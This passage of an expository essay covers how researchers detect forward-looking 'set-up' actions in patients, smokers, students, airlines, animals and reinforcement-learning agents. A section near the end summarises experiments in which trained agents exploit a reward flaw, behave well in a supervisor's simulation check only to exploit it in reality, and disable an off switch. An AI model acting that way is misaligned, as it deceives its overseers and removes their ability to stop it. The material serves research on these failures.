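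Even a little foresight makes a practical difference. In the model, the reduction in spending caused by a deductible is 25% to 50% smaller for patients with a δ of 0.2 than it would be if they ignored the future. Patients who can't find $150 in March, or don't understand how the deductible works, would behave much like impatient ones, so a low δ doesn't necessarily mean impatience.

Later studies disagree about which price matters more. Li and Cui, in *Static and Dynamic Incentives in Individual Outpatient Claims*, list Brot-Goldberg and colleagues (2017), Abaluck and colleagues (2018) and Dalton and colleagues (2020) among those that favour the current price. On the other side they list Klein and colleagues (2022), who studied Dutch patients, and Johansson and colleagues (2023), who studied Swedes approaching 85, when some of their charges ended.

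Estimates of how much weight patients give the future differ even within Medicare's drug plans. Dalton and colleagues estimated that patients give it no weight, while Einav and colleagues (2015) estimated that a benefit loses 4% of its weight with each week of delay. At that rate, a saving a year away would count for about 12% of its value (0.96^52 ≈ 0.12).

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the RAND experiment. Keeler and Rolph (1988) used it to argue that patients respond to current prices, whereas Li and Cui found that the future price had about four times as much influence as the current one. Li and Cui counted outpatient visits instead of spending, because patients usually decide whether to see a doctor but doctors influence how much treatment costs. They also found that people who rarely saw a doctor responded to the future price, while frequent patients responded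 to the current one. Averaging the two groups would make everyone look moderately far-sighted.

A study of childbirth by Guo and Zhang (2019), which Li and Cui also describe, tested whether prospective parents are fully far-sighted. These parents know that a large bill is coming. If that bill is enough to take them past the deductible, earlier care adds almost nothing to what they pay over the year, so fully far-sighted parents would ignore the spot price. Guo and Zhang rejected the hypothesis that parents do so. Their finding is compatible with that of Aron-Dine and colleagues, because patients can respond to both the spot price and the future price.

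### Smoking before a tax takes effect

In the "rational addiction" model of economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, present and future smoking are complements: smoking today makes smoking tomorrow more enjoyable. A smoker who expects cigarette prices to rise therefore has less reason to keep up the habit, and should cut down before the increase.

Early tests of the model checked whether people smoked less in the year before a price increase. But Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that American states had passed only 8 of 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance, so smokers could hardly have known about the others that early. Gruber and Köszegi instead compared smoking before and after a state passed a tax increase, while the old tax still applied. In 68 cases, the tax rose at least a month after the law passed, and in one case it rose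 seven months after.

The smoking data came from birth certificates, which in most states recorded how many cigarettes the mother smoked. The data covered more than 5,000 births for a typical state and month. Mothers smoked less after a state had passed a cigarette tax but before it took effect. During that period, a tax large enough to raise the price by 10% reduced their smoking by about 1.8%, or 1.5% after allowing for a separate trend in each state.

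Shops did not appear to raise their prices early. In May 1997, for instance, Alaska passed a cigarette tax increase of 70 cents a pack, to begin in October. The price rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth.

Cigarette sales, however, rose because people stocked up. When California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January, monthly sales went from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then fell to about 6. Buying a pack early is also a set-up action, because it lets the buyer smoke it later without paying the higher tax. The announcement therefore made buying early more attractive and smoking less attractive, so anyone who used sales to measure smoking would have wrongly concluded that smoking had increased.

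Smokers who look ahead may still fail to carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi show that smokers who underestimate how hard it will be to quit would also respond to a future tax, and that their data can't distinguish these smokers from the ones in Becker and Murphy's model. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had stopped by then.

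*Price Isn't Everything* (Rees-Jones and Rozema, 2023) raises a more basic challenge. States usually raise cigarette taxes after a public argument about smoking, and often alongside other measures against it. Rees-Jones and Rozema examined 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009 and tracked four influences other than price: political donations by the tobacco industry, funding for antismoking programmes, newspaper headlines about cigarettes, and bans on smoking in particular places. All four tended to rise around the time of a tax change, mostly before it.

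Rees-Jones and Rozema used the same kind of birth records and reproduced the earlier result. For each dollar of tax that a state had passed but not yet imposed, mothers smoked about 8% less. After they accounted for the four other influences, the estimate fell to 3%, and the margin of error included zero. The estimated response to taxes already in force also fell by about half. In states that raised their tax, smoking had been declining gradually for up to two years beforehand, with no clear drop when legislators voted or when the tax began.

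Rees-Jones and Rozema found that only headlines without the word "tax" were associated with less smoking, which suggests that news about smoking itself mattered more than news about the tax. This weakens the objection that, because smokers learn about a tax from headlines, accounting for headlines would remove part of the response that Gruber and Köszegi wanted to measure.

Rees-Jones and Rozema's estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so it is compatible with anything from a 7% fall per dollar to a 1% rise. The true response could be nearly as large as the original 8%, and they don't conclude that smokers ignore future taxes. They object that the passing of a tax law does more than announce a future tax. People also learn other things from it, just as they would learn of a fire from a sign that reads "door blocked by fire".

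### Textbooks that may lose their resale value

Students who buy a textbook can usually sell it at the end of the course, unless the publisher has brought out a new edition. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2009), in *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward-Looking?*, tested whether students take this risk into account when they buy the book. The textbook market suits this test because students buy and sell only a few months apart, and they can't easily delay buying a book they need for a particular term.

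Their data cover every textbook in economics, biology and psychology sold at a large sample of college bookstores from 1997 to 2001. In *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking?*, an earlier version of the article, Chevalier and Goolsbee (2005) explain that a new copy cost about the same throughout the life of an edition. They add that most large shops bought copies back for half the price of a new one if a class was going to use the book again, but paid nothing for an outdated edition.

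A $78 book has a net cost of $39 if the student is certain to be able to sell it back for $39, and costs the full $78 if a new edition is certain to come out first. Otherwise, the expected cost depends on the chance of a new edition. That chance was zero in an edition's first year, rose to 18% per term after about two and a half years, and was much lower for books that had gone more than three years without a new edition. At 18%, the expected cost is $78 − 0.82 × $39, or about $46.

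Since the price on the shelf hardly changed, students couldn't respond by paying less, only by buying fewer copies. The researchers knew how many students were assigned each book and how many copies the shops sold. They estimated that a 1% higher price would reduce sales of new copies by 0.9% if a new edition was certain not to appear that term, and by 3.7% if it was certain to appear. A student who expects to get half the money back bears only half of any price increase, so has less reason to be deterred by it.

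They also estimated what share of the price students acted as if they would recover by reselling the book when no new edition came out. This share would be zero for students who never thought about resale, and between 49% and 73% for fully far-sighted students, depending on whether they sold to the shop or directly to another student. The estimate was 77%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the top of this range. Students seem to have considered new editions about as carefully as the standard theory assumes.

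Students' sensitivity to price rose and fell with the chance of a new edition, almost doubling when that chance was high. The supply of used copies can't explain this pattern. As an edition ages, more second-hand copies circulate among friends, which might make students less willing to pay for a new copy, but that supply keeps growing, so it doesn't account for the later fall in sensitivity. Students who planned to keep their books can't explain the result either, because they have no reason to care about new editions and would make the whole group look less far-sighted.

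Other research makes the result less secure. Bond and Iizuka (2005), in *Durable Goods Price Cycles*, found that textbook prices rise as an edition approaches its end. If so, the current price changes along with the expected resale value, and the test relies more heavily on the statistical model to separate their effects. *Durable Goods Adoption and the Consumer Discount Factor*, which studies a change in Norway's rules on book prices, found that buyers who could wait for a price cut were far more impatient than interest rates would imply. Both findings could be right, because waiting to read a book is a different sacrifice from waiting to get money back for one. Still, the Norwegian result is a reason not to assume that all book buyers plan like American students.

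### Fares before a rival arrives

In the examples so far, people respond to prices or laws they can't influence. But a firm may be able to influence whether a possible competitor enters its market. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) studied established American airlines facing Southwest, a low-cost carrier that was expanding quickly. Southwest started serving 21 new airports between 1993 and 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*.

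Goolsbee and Syverson needed to know when an airline had reason to expect Southwest on a particular route. Suppose Southwest already flies from airport A to other cities and then begins flying from airport B, but not between A and B. An earlier version of *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2004) explains that this sharply raises the chance that Southwest will soon connect the two. Airlines already flying from A to B then face a new threat, although Southwest does not fly their route directly.

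Incumbent airlines cut their fares significantly. More than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before it had flown the route, so a study that compared fares just before and just after its first flight would have missed most of the effect.

The airlines did not cut fares on routes from competing airports in the same area that Southwest didn't serve. This suggests that fares on the threatened routes were not falling because of a citywide change, such as lower costs or weaker demand in the cities Southwest chose. It is harder to rule out a change in present competition on the threatened route itself. Once Southwest serves both airports, passengers may be able to fly Southwest between them by changing planes, and a rival airline might cut its fares to match.

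Even if the airlines were responding to Southwest's possible future entry, they could have been trying to deter it by making the route look unattractive. Or they could have been accommodating it, which means accepting that Southwest would come and preparing for it, for example by winning passengers' loyalty beforehand. Goolsbee and Syverson found suggestive evidence of loyalty-building connected with frequent-flyer schemes, but only weak evidence that the airlines added capacity. They describe the overall evidence on deterrence and accommodation as mixed.

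### Why a response in the middle points to deterrence

Researchers can tell these aims apart by comparing routes where the rival's arrival is unlikely, uncertain and almost certain. Suppose an early fare cut costs an airline $1 million, and a rival's arrival would cost it $10 million. The rival follows the same kind of noisy choice rule as the traveller earlier, and the fare cut reduces the route's appeal to it by the same amount in all three cases. An airline interested only in deterrence gains $10 million times the fall in the chance of entry, while one interested only in loyalty gains, say, $1.5 million if the rival comes and nothing if it doesn't.

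| Chance of entry without a fare cut | Chance of entry with a fare cut | Value for deterrence | Value for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $0.1 million | $0.015 million |
| 62% | 38% | $2.4 million | $0.57 million |
| 98% | 95% | $0.3 million | $1.43 million |

An airline that wants to deter a rival from entering cuts fares only when the chance of entry is middling. When the rival probably won't enter, there is little to prevent, and when it almost certainly will, a fare cut is unlikely to stop it. An airline that wants loyal passengers cuts fares only when entry is almost certain, because loyalty becomes more valuable as entry becomes more likely. A response that is strongest at middling probabilities therefore suggests deterrence.

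Ellison and Ellison (2011) used this idea in *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents Prior to Patent Expiration*. When a drug's patent runs out, other companies can sell cheap generic copies. The original maker can hope to influence whether they enter only in markets of intermediate size, because a small market may attract none of them whatever it does, and a large one will attract them anyway.

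A drug maker can deter generic competitors by advertising less before its patent expires. Advertising a drug to doctors also creates demand for generic copies, because pharmacists can often substitute them. Letting demand fade therefore makes the market less attractive to competitors. Ellison and Ellison found that makers in mid-sized markets advertised less than others and were more likely to cut their advertising just before the patent ran out.

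Planning for competition in general does not easily explain this pattern. A company that simply expected to lose customers to generics would have the most reason to stop advertising in the largest markets, where competition was most certain. But the argument assumes that, without deterrence, advertising would rise or fall steadily with market size. The same dip could appear if mid-sized markets contained more drugs that companies advertise little for other reasons, such as drugs used mainly in hospitals.

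The test also shows why the size of a firm's response can be a poor guide to how much it cares about the future. The makers in the largest markets may have had the most to lose from generics, and may have thought about them constantly, but they could not keep them out. Likewise, in the bottom row of the table, the airline seeking deterrence leaves its fares unchanged although it is almost certain to lose $10 million.

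### From future conditions to a particular action

When present conditions stay the same, these designs identify how people respond to what they expect later, but not whether one particular action is linked to another. A patient who joins a plan in October faces a higher future price for every kind of care until the end of the year. If they skip a check-up as a result, there may be no specific later treatment that the check-up would have made cheaper. They may just expect not to get past the deductible.

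The textbook case comes closest to a single pair of actions, since the student buys and resells the same copy. But the data are total sales for each book, so they don't show which students bought a copy because they planned to resell it, or whether those students later resold it.

The fares and the advertising are further from such a pair. An airline could lower its fares to keep Southwest away, to prepare for a price war, or to fill frequent-flyer accounts, and the threat of entry changes the value of all three. Comparing cases with different chances of entry helps to separate these aims, but it requires assuming how the value of each aim varies with that chance.

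A change that affected only one later action would come closer to a link score. Suppose a patient needs a $3,000 operation that can safely be done in December or the following January, and the patient's plan has a $1,200 deductible that resets on 1 January. If the operation is in December, a $150 doctor's visit in March reduces the patient's bill for the operation by $150, so the visit is free in the end. If the operation is in January, the visit doesn't reduce that bill. If a hospital assigned the dates at random and told patients in February, the difference in March visits between the two groups would measure how much those visits depended on having the operation that year.

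The hospital would still have to make sure the date didn't affect March visits in some other way. Patients with a January date might see a doctor more often because the longer wait made them anxious, which would hide part of the link. The link could also be hidden in patients who expected other care to get them past the deductible, because they would have the same reason to go in March with either date, just as a second door gives the traveller a reason to fetch the key when the first is blocked.

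## Foresight, habit and training

Students who bought fewer textbooks near the end of an edition may have estimated the resale value each term. Or they may have learned to avoid old editions after losing money on them, without thinking about resale. A preparatory action can come from planning at the time, from a habit built by past rewards, or from adaptation during earlier design or training.

Suppose three travellers use the road with the key. One compares the routes every day. Another has gone home through the door so often that they turn off for the key without thinking. The third is a delivery robot that follows a route its engineers worked out years ago. While the door works, all three fetch the key. Then the door closes for good, and a kind of sign none of them has seen before goes up at the start of the road.

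| | First trip with the sign | After many trips to a blocked door | After practice or reprogramming that covers days with and without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller who plans | Leaves the key | Leaves the key | Leaves it on days with the sign |
| Traveller with a habit | Fetches the key | Gradually stops | Leaves it on days with the sign |
| Robot with a fixed route | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Leaves it on days with the sign |

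The first trip distinguishes planning from the habit and the fixed route, and the later trips distinguish the habit from the fixed route. All three behave alike again in the last column, so an experimenter who waits until behaviour has settled would give each a link score of 1. A familiar sign is also a poor test of planning, because the traveller may have one habit for days with the sign and another for days without it.

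### Whose link the score measures

Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat connected to it would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once training ends and the policy is frozen, it generally doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions do.

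In the mazes described earlier, the link score depends on whether the agent can replan. To find out what the agent would do without the door, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez ran their planning software again with the move through the door forbidden. If they had instead built a wall across the doorway and run the finished policy, it would still have gone for the key, because it chooses moves based only on position and keys, and neither reveals the wall. The planning software therefore has a link score of 1, and the finished policy has a score of 0.

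A frozen policy can still respond to new information if that information is part of its input. The small OpenAI model in the grid experiment picked up the key far less often when the grid had no door, without being retrained. Its earlier training had produced a policy that covers grids with and without a door.

Which system to test depends on the question. We should test a robot as it is to find out whether it will waste time on the key tomorrow, but to find out why it fetches keys at all, we should ask what its engineers would have done if there had been no door.

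Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also estimate links from recorded behaviour, by inferring a reward function and then planning with it. They tested this method on records that planning software had produced. Applied to records of the traveller who has a habit, it could report a strong link that the traveller would not show on the first trip with the sign, because the method, rather than the traveller, does the planning.

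### Jays that store food for the morning

An experimenter usually has to let an animal experience a change for the animal to learn about it, and that experience can itself build or weaken a habit. Raby and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in a study of eight western scrub-jays, birds that store food and come back for it later.

The birds spent alternate mornings shut in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. During this phase, according to *Time in mind*, they received only powdered food, which they couldn't store. Then, on a single evening and without warning, the experimenters gave them whole pieces. The birds stored an average of about 16.3 pieces in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The birds had already eaten their fill, so they weren't simply responding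 to hunger at the time.

Here, storing food sets up eating it the next morning. The free breakfast works like a guarantee test, and the birds stored only a third as much food in the room that had it. They had never stored food in either room before, so past rewards for storing it there can't explain the difference.

The birds might have stored food in any place they associated with hunger. In a second experiment, both rooms provided breakfast, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. According to *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015), the birds mostly stored each food in the room that would lack it.

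One explanation of such results, which *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* calls the Future Planning Hypothesis, is that the birds recall what happened, where and when. But a simpler rule, such as storing each food wherever it has been scarce, could produce the same results. Evolution could have supplied that rule, as engineers supplied the robot's route. Scrub-jays have a strong inborn tendency to store food, and *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* notes that they do so even when they get nothing from it later. The evidence is also mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not store food in this selective way, and that some results in this field have failed to replicate.

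### Apes and ravens that save tools

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to release grapes from an apparatus by pushing a tube into it. In the test, a panel blocked the apparatus while each ape chose among the tube and three useless objects. The ape then left the room, and the experimenters removed any objects it had not taken. An hour later the ape could return and use the tube if it had taken it and brought it back.

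Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that they succeeded 7 times on average, but one ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. An ape choosing at random would have picked the tube 4 times on average. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then did 12 trials with a 14-hour overnight wait, and brought the tube back about half the time. In a third experiment, which used a hook as the tool, apes succeeded even though they did not see the apparatus when they chose.

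Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who studies ape cognition, told Science News that these results don't demonstrate planning. The apes had practised with the tube but not with the other objects, and most didn't bring it back consistently until halfway through the trials. One would expect this if they were learning to associate the tube with grapes.

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule this out with a fourth experiment, in which two new apes got a reward for bringing the hook back, without having to use it. If carrying the hook had merely become associated with food, these apes should have done as well as the others, but they brought it back only 2 times out of 16.

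Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran similar tests on ravens. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to give a bottle cap to a person, each in return for good food. They also spent five minutes with some useless objects and learned that these brought nothing. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, sets out the tests in the order in which the ravens did them:

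| Options | Wait before using the object | Trials with the stone | Trials with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful object and three useless ones | 15 minutes | 14 | 36 |
| The same, plus a small piece of food | 15 minutes | 14 | 14 |
| Useful object and three useless ones | 17 hours | 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus a small piece of food | None | 14 | 14 |

The ravens chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance, and almost every time in the last two tests. Markus Böckle of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that this was the first clear evidence that any animal besides humans could transfer planning to new kinds of behaviour. However, the ravens did better with a 17-hour wait than with the earlier 15-minute waits. This fits a gradual effect of practice, but would be surprising if looking further ahead were the hard part.

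### How a reward can make earlier steps valuable

Lind tested whether learning by association could produce such results without any thought of the future. The model stores a value v for each action in each situation, and a value w for each situation. When an action leads from one situation to the next, both change:

change in v = 0.2 × (u + w′ − v)

change in w = 0.2 × (u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of the next situation, which is 6 for good food, 2 for the small piece and 0 for a stone or an apparatus, and w′ is its learned value. With a learning rate of 0.2, each experience closes a fifth of the gap. The animal then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(v), the same kind of rule as the noisy traveller's.

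Suppose a raven practises taking a stone to the apparatus and dropping it in. Every action starts with a value of 1, the apparatus starts with no learned value, and we ignore the model's small penalty for each action. The first time, the apparatus still has no value, so the value of taking the stone falls to 0.8. Dropping the stone in then brings food, which raises the apparatus's value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time, because the apparatus now has value, the value of taking the stone rises to 0.88.

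After 8 practice trials, the minimum for the stone, taking the stone has a value of 3.1. After 35 trials, the number for the bottle cap, taking the cap has a value of 6.0. The simulated animals then choose the cap over the small piece of food, whose value is at most 2, at odds of more than 50 to 1. Their choice depends only on values already stored, although it looks like self-control for the sake of a larger reward later. When Lind removed w, so that only an immediate reward could strengthen an action, the simulated animals never learned to take the useful object.

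Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' advantage over the apes, which had less training and no practice with the useless objects. They underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and matched the results of the apes' fourth experiment least well. Lind also had to guess several quantities, including the value of each food and how much the ravens learned from handling the useless objects. The conclusion is only that these studies can't rule out associative learning, and it doesn't extend to the jays, because the model leaves out the inborn tendencies of animals that store food.

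The model also predicts what happens after an announced removal. Suppose a traveller learns in this way, fetching the key has reached a value of 6, and walking past it has a fixed value of 1. The door then closes, but the traveller does not understand the new sign announcing this. Each trip to the blocked door lowers the door's value, and the value of fetching the key begins to fall only after the door's value has dropped.

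| Fruitless trips so far | Probability of fetching the key | Link score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.501 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.64 |

An experimenter who averaged over all the trips would report a moderate link but couldn't tell whether the traveller had planned a little or learned slowly. Reporting the first trip separately avoids this problem.

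### Replies to the associative account

Part of the dispute is about what planning means. In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where no inborn tendency helps it. Lind argues that the model satisfies this definition even though it can't imagine outcomes. If so, the definition is too broad to separate foresight from habit.

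Another reply is that apes that merely valued the hook should have carried it in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment too. Lind answers that those apes never earned a reward by using the hook in the test, and that more time passed between picking it up and getting the food. Both differences would weaken the association. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which apes saved objects to trade for food, acknowledges that after so much training, the apes may have picked the object because of its long history of reward.

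Bräuer and Call had already tried to avoid the problem that apes may value a familiar tool for itself, by giving them only raw material. They gave 25 apes two wooden boards, which the apes could bite into sticks. After eight minutes, the apes got brief access to an apparatus in which each stick could push out one grape. The apparatus held eight grapes in some trials and one in others. In a third condition, the eight grapes lay on a table, where the apes would need no tools. The apes made sticks in advance more often when eight grapes were in the apparatus than when they were on the table. Apes that valued sticks for their own sake would have made them equally often in both conditions.

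Even so, the apes prepared fewer than two sticks per trial when they could have used eight. The grapes were also in plain view while they worked, and in training they had seen that sticks release grapes from tubes. Seeing grapes in tubes could therefore have prompted them to make sticks without thinking about what would happen eight minutes later. However, when access lasted only 50 seconds, apes that prepared sticks in advance didn't get significantly more grapes, because they could also make sticks on the spot. Bräuer and Call take this as a sign that the apes prepared because of the coming task rather than the amount of reward.

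*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that association can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want. This is good evidence that the ability is inborn, but it doesn't show whether a trained raven plans.

### Lowering the worth of the reward

Psychologists also use a test called outcome devaluation to separate goals from habits. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes that food less valuable to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A rat that presses to get the food should press less than a rat whose food was not devalued, while a rat that presses out of habit should press as often as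 before, at least at first.

Because the lever delivers no food during the test, the rat never experiences it producing the devalued food. Any early difference must come from combining what the rat already knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. Lind recommends testing planning without rewards for the same reason. The ape and raven studies usually rewarded correct choices, so the animals could keep learning during the test.

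In Lind's model, the stored value of taking an object changes only after the animal takes it, so a raven that had eaten its fill of the good food would still choose the bottle cap on the first trial of a devaluation test. If the raven chose something else, that would be evidence against the model, unless the meal had reduced its interest in everything. To check for this, the experimenter can train two actions that earn different foods and devalue only one food.

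Devaluation leaves every action available and makes its result worth less. An announced removal leaves the result as attractive as ever but takes away an action that leads to it. For a traveller who wants to be home in time for a radio programme, cancelling the programme and blocking the door both make the key pointless. The two tests can disagree in more complicated cases:

| | Door blocked, with notice | Programme cancelled, with notice |
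|---|---|---|
| The key opens only this door, and the traveller wants only the programme | Leaves the key | Leaves the key |
| The key also opens a second door on another short way home | Fetches the key | Leaves the key |
| The shortcut also passes a bakery that the traveller likes | Leaves the key | Fetches the key |

Devaluation therefore tests whether the set-up action depends on wanting a particular result, while removal tests whether it depends on a particular later action. Either test can reveal a habit if the experimenter looks at the first choice after the change. Raby and colleagues' design can also reveal one, because their birds couldn't store food while they were learning about the two breakfasts.

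### When someone overrides a program's actions

The first table relies on the assumption that retraining would update the robot's route. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, even if the reward stays the same. They study cases where a program chooses one action but a supervisor, safety device or fault makes it carry out another.

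Suppose a guard at the door sends the program back to the road nine times out of ten when it tries to enter. Fetching the key now loses 2.2 minutes on average (0.1 × 8 − 3 = −2.2), so the program would do better to leave it. Whether it learns this depends on how the algorithm values the step after fetching the key.

- Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow. That action is going through the door, so fetching the key still appears to save the usual 5 minutes and the program goes on fetching it.
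- "Virtual Sarsa" assumes that the program will do whatever its own policy recommends at the door. The policy recommends going through, so the result is the same.
- "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that the program actually carried out, which is usually keeping to the road. It learns to leave the key.
- Evolution strategies try out many variations of a policy and favour those that earn more in total. They also learn to leave the key.

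If the experimenter compares training with and without the guard, the link score is 0 for the first two and 1 for the others. Q-learning scores 0 because the value it assigns to the key doesn't depend on the guard, even though that value comes entirely from the door.

Langlois and Everitt prove in general that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa settle on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, as long as they keep trying every action in every situation. They also prove that empirical Sarsa, when it settles at all, allows for future interference but ignores interference with the action it is choosing now. Methods that maximise total reward, such as evolution strategies, take both kinds of interference into account. An earlier study had suggested that an algorithm's response to interference depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or about some other policy. Virtual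 Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interference.

They also tested the four algorithms on a task with a suspicious supervisor. The program chooses between a simulation and the real task, though one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the job properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the program acts in reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program loses 3.

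| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten switch. Each algorithm's learned behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs. With evolution strategies, good behaviour in the simulation is a set-up action, because the program gives up 1 point there so that the supervisor will let it take 3 in reality. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here, because these two algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

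Ignoring interference can also be harmful. In one test, a supervisor might stop the program before it reached its goal, unless the program first disabled an off switch. In another, the program could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, whereas empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

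A designer can sometimes get the better behaviour in both tests by changing what the program records. If the program with the guard records that it tried the door and ended up on the road, Q-learning treats the guard as part of the world, learns that trying the door saves only 0.8 minutes on average, and stops fetching the key. If the program records only that it kept to the road, trying the door keeps its full value. An experimenter who removes an action by overriding it therefore needs to know which one the program records, because the same guard can produce a link score of 0 or 1.

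## What interventions cannot identify

In the example of the guard at the door, the link score depended on which action the program recorded. An outside observer can't see such details, only behaviour. If two different agents would produce exactly the same data, an observer can't tell them apart by collecting more of the same data. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if it has the same value for every agent that could have produced the data.

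### Guessing the plan from the actions

Software that tries to infer people's goals from their actions runs into this problem. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) describes an operator on a space station who opens a panel and starts a generator. A plan to get more power and a plan to make more oxygen both begin with these two steps. If the two plans were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after both steps.

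The steps an operator doesn't take next are also evidence of their goal. The oxygen plan ends with starting an oxygen generator. Suppose an operator who wants oxygen chooses at random each time between starting the generator and doing a routine check, while an operator who wants power has only routine checks left. Three checks in a row are then eight times as likely if the operator wants power.

This calculation requires a list of possible plans and a probability for each. Goldman and colleagues also allow for actions done for their own sake, such as glancing at a temperature reading. But waiting for a missing last step doesn't help distinguish the hurried traveller from the key collector, because both go on to use the door.

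A lasting, unrecorded influence can also look like planning. For example, a firm might stay open through a bad year because it expects to profit later, or because it has loyal customers who don't appear in the data. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of models of competing firms, treats this as a key issue.

### Inferring rewards from recorded behaviour

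Observers can learn more if they make an assumption about how the agent plans. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested their method of inferring rewards and replanning on 10,000 recorded routes from each planner. They compared the resulting link scores with those calculated from the true rewards, using the simplest maze and smaller versions of the shortcut and traffic environments.

The estimates became more accurate as the recorded behaviour became more varied. The noisy traveller example shows why mistakes are useful. Suppose the traveller also makes mistakes at the door, going through it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 8)) = 0.982 when carrying the key. For simplicity, assume they ignore these mistakes when deciding whether to fetch the key. In 10,000 trips, they fetch the key about 9,240 times and walk past the working door on about 166 of those trips.

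An observer who knows the formula can calculate the link score from the travellers' choices, without blocking the door. The share of trips with the key implies that fetching it is worth 5 minutes overall, and the 166 mistakes imply that the door is worth 8. The key without the door must therefore be worth 5 − 8 = −3 minutes, which gives a link score of 0.742. For an equally noisy key collector, fetching the key is worth 10 minutes overall, so the key alone is worth 2 minutes and the score is 0.262. If the travellers made almost no mistakes, neither would ever walk past the door, and the observer couldn't tell whether it was worth 8 minutes or 80.

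At the other extreme, when the planners chose almost at random, the inferred rewards became very inaccurate but the link scores did not. A planner that chooses entirely at random at every junction will do the same after a removal, so its link score is 0 whatever its goal is.

The method's success depends on assumptions that a removal experiment avoids. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez gave it the true effects of each action. They also inferred the rewards using the same planning procedure that generated the routes, with the same amount of randomness. Suppose the traveller is more careful at the door than at the fork, so the multiplier at the door is 1 instead of 0.5. An observer who assumes 0.5 everywhere would conclude that the door is worth 16 minutes and report a score of 0.92, although the true score is still 0.742.

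### Why any discount factor fits

The calculation for the noisy traveller also assumed that a minute saved at the door counts as much as a minute saved at the fork. If the later minute has a weight of only δ, the observer knows that

5 = value of the errand itself + 8δ

The value of the errand includes the 3-minute detour, but also anything the traveller enjoys or dislikes about it, which the observer can't time.

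| Weight on the later saving (δ) | Value of the errand itself, in minutes | Fetches the key with the door blocked | Link score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.182 | 0.742 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.302 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.924 | 0 |

All three travellers fetch the key on 92.4% of ordinary trips, so someone who only watches them can't rule out any score from 0 to 0.742.

Magnac and Thesmar published a general version of this result in 2002. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of pay-offs reproduces the observed choices exactly. The proof works like the table. The observed choices determine how much better one option is than another overall, the assumed discount factor determines how much of that difference comes from the future, and the immediate pay-off makes up the rest.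 Researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

### When the future changes but the present doesn't

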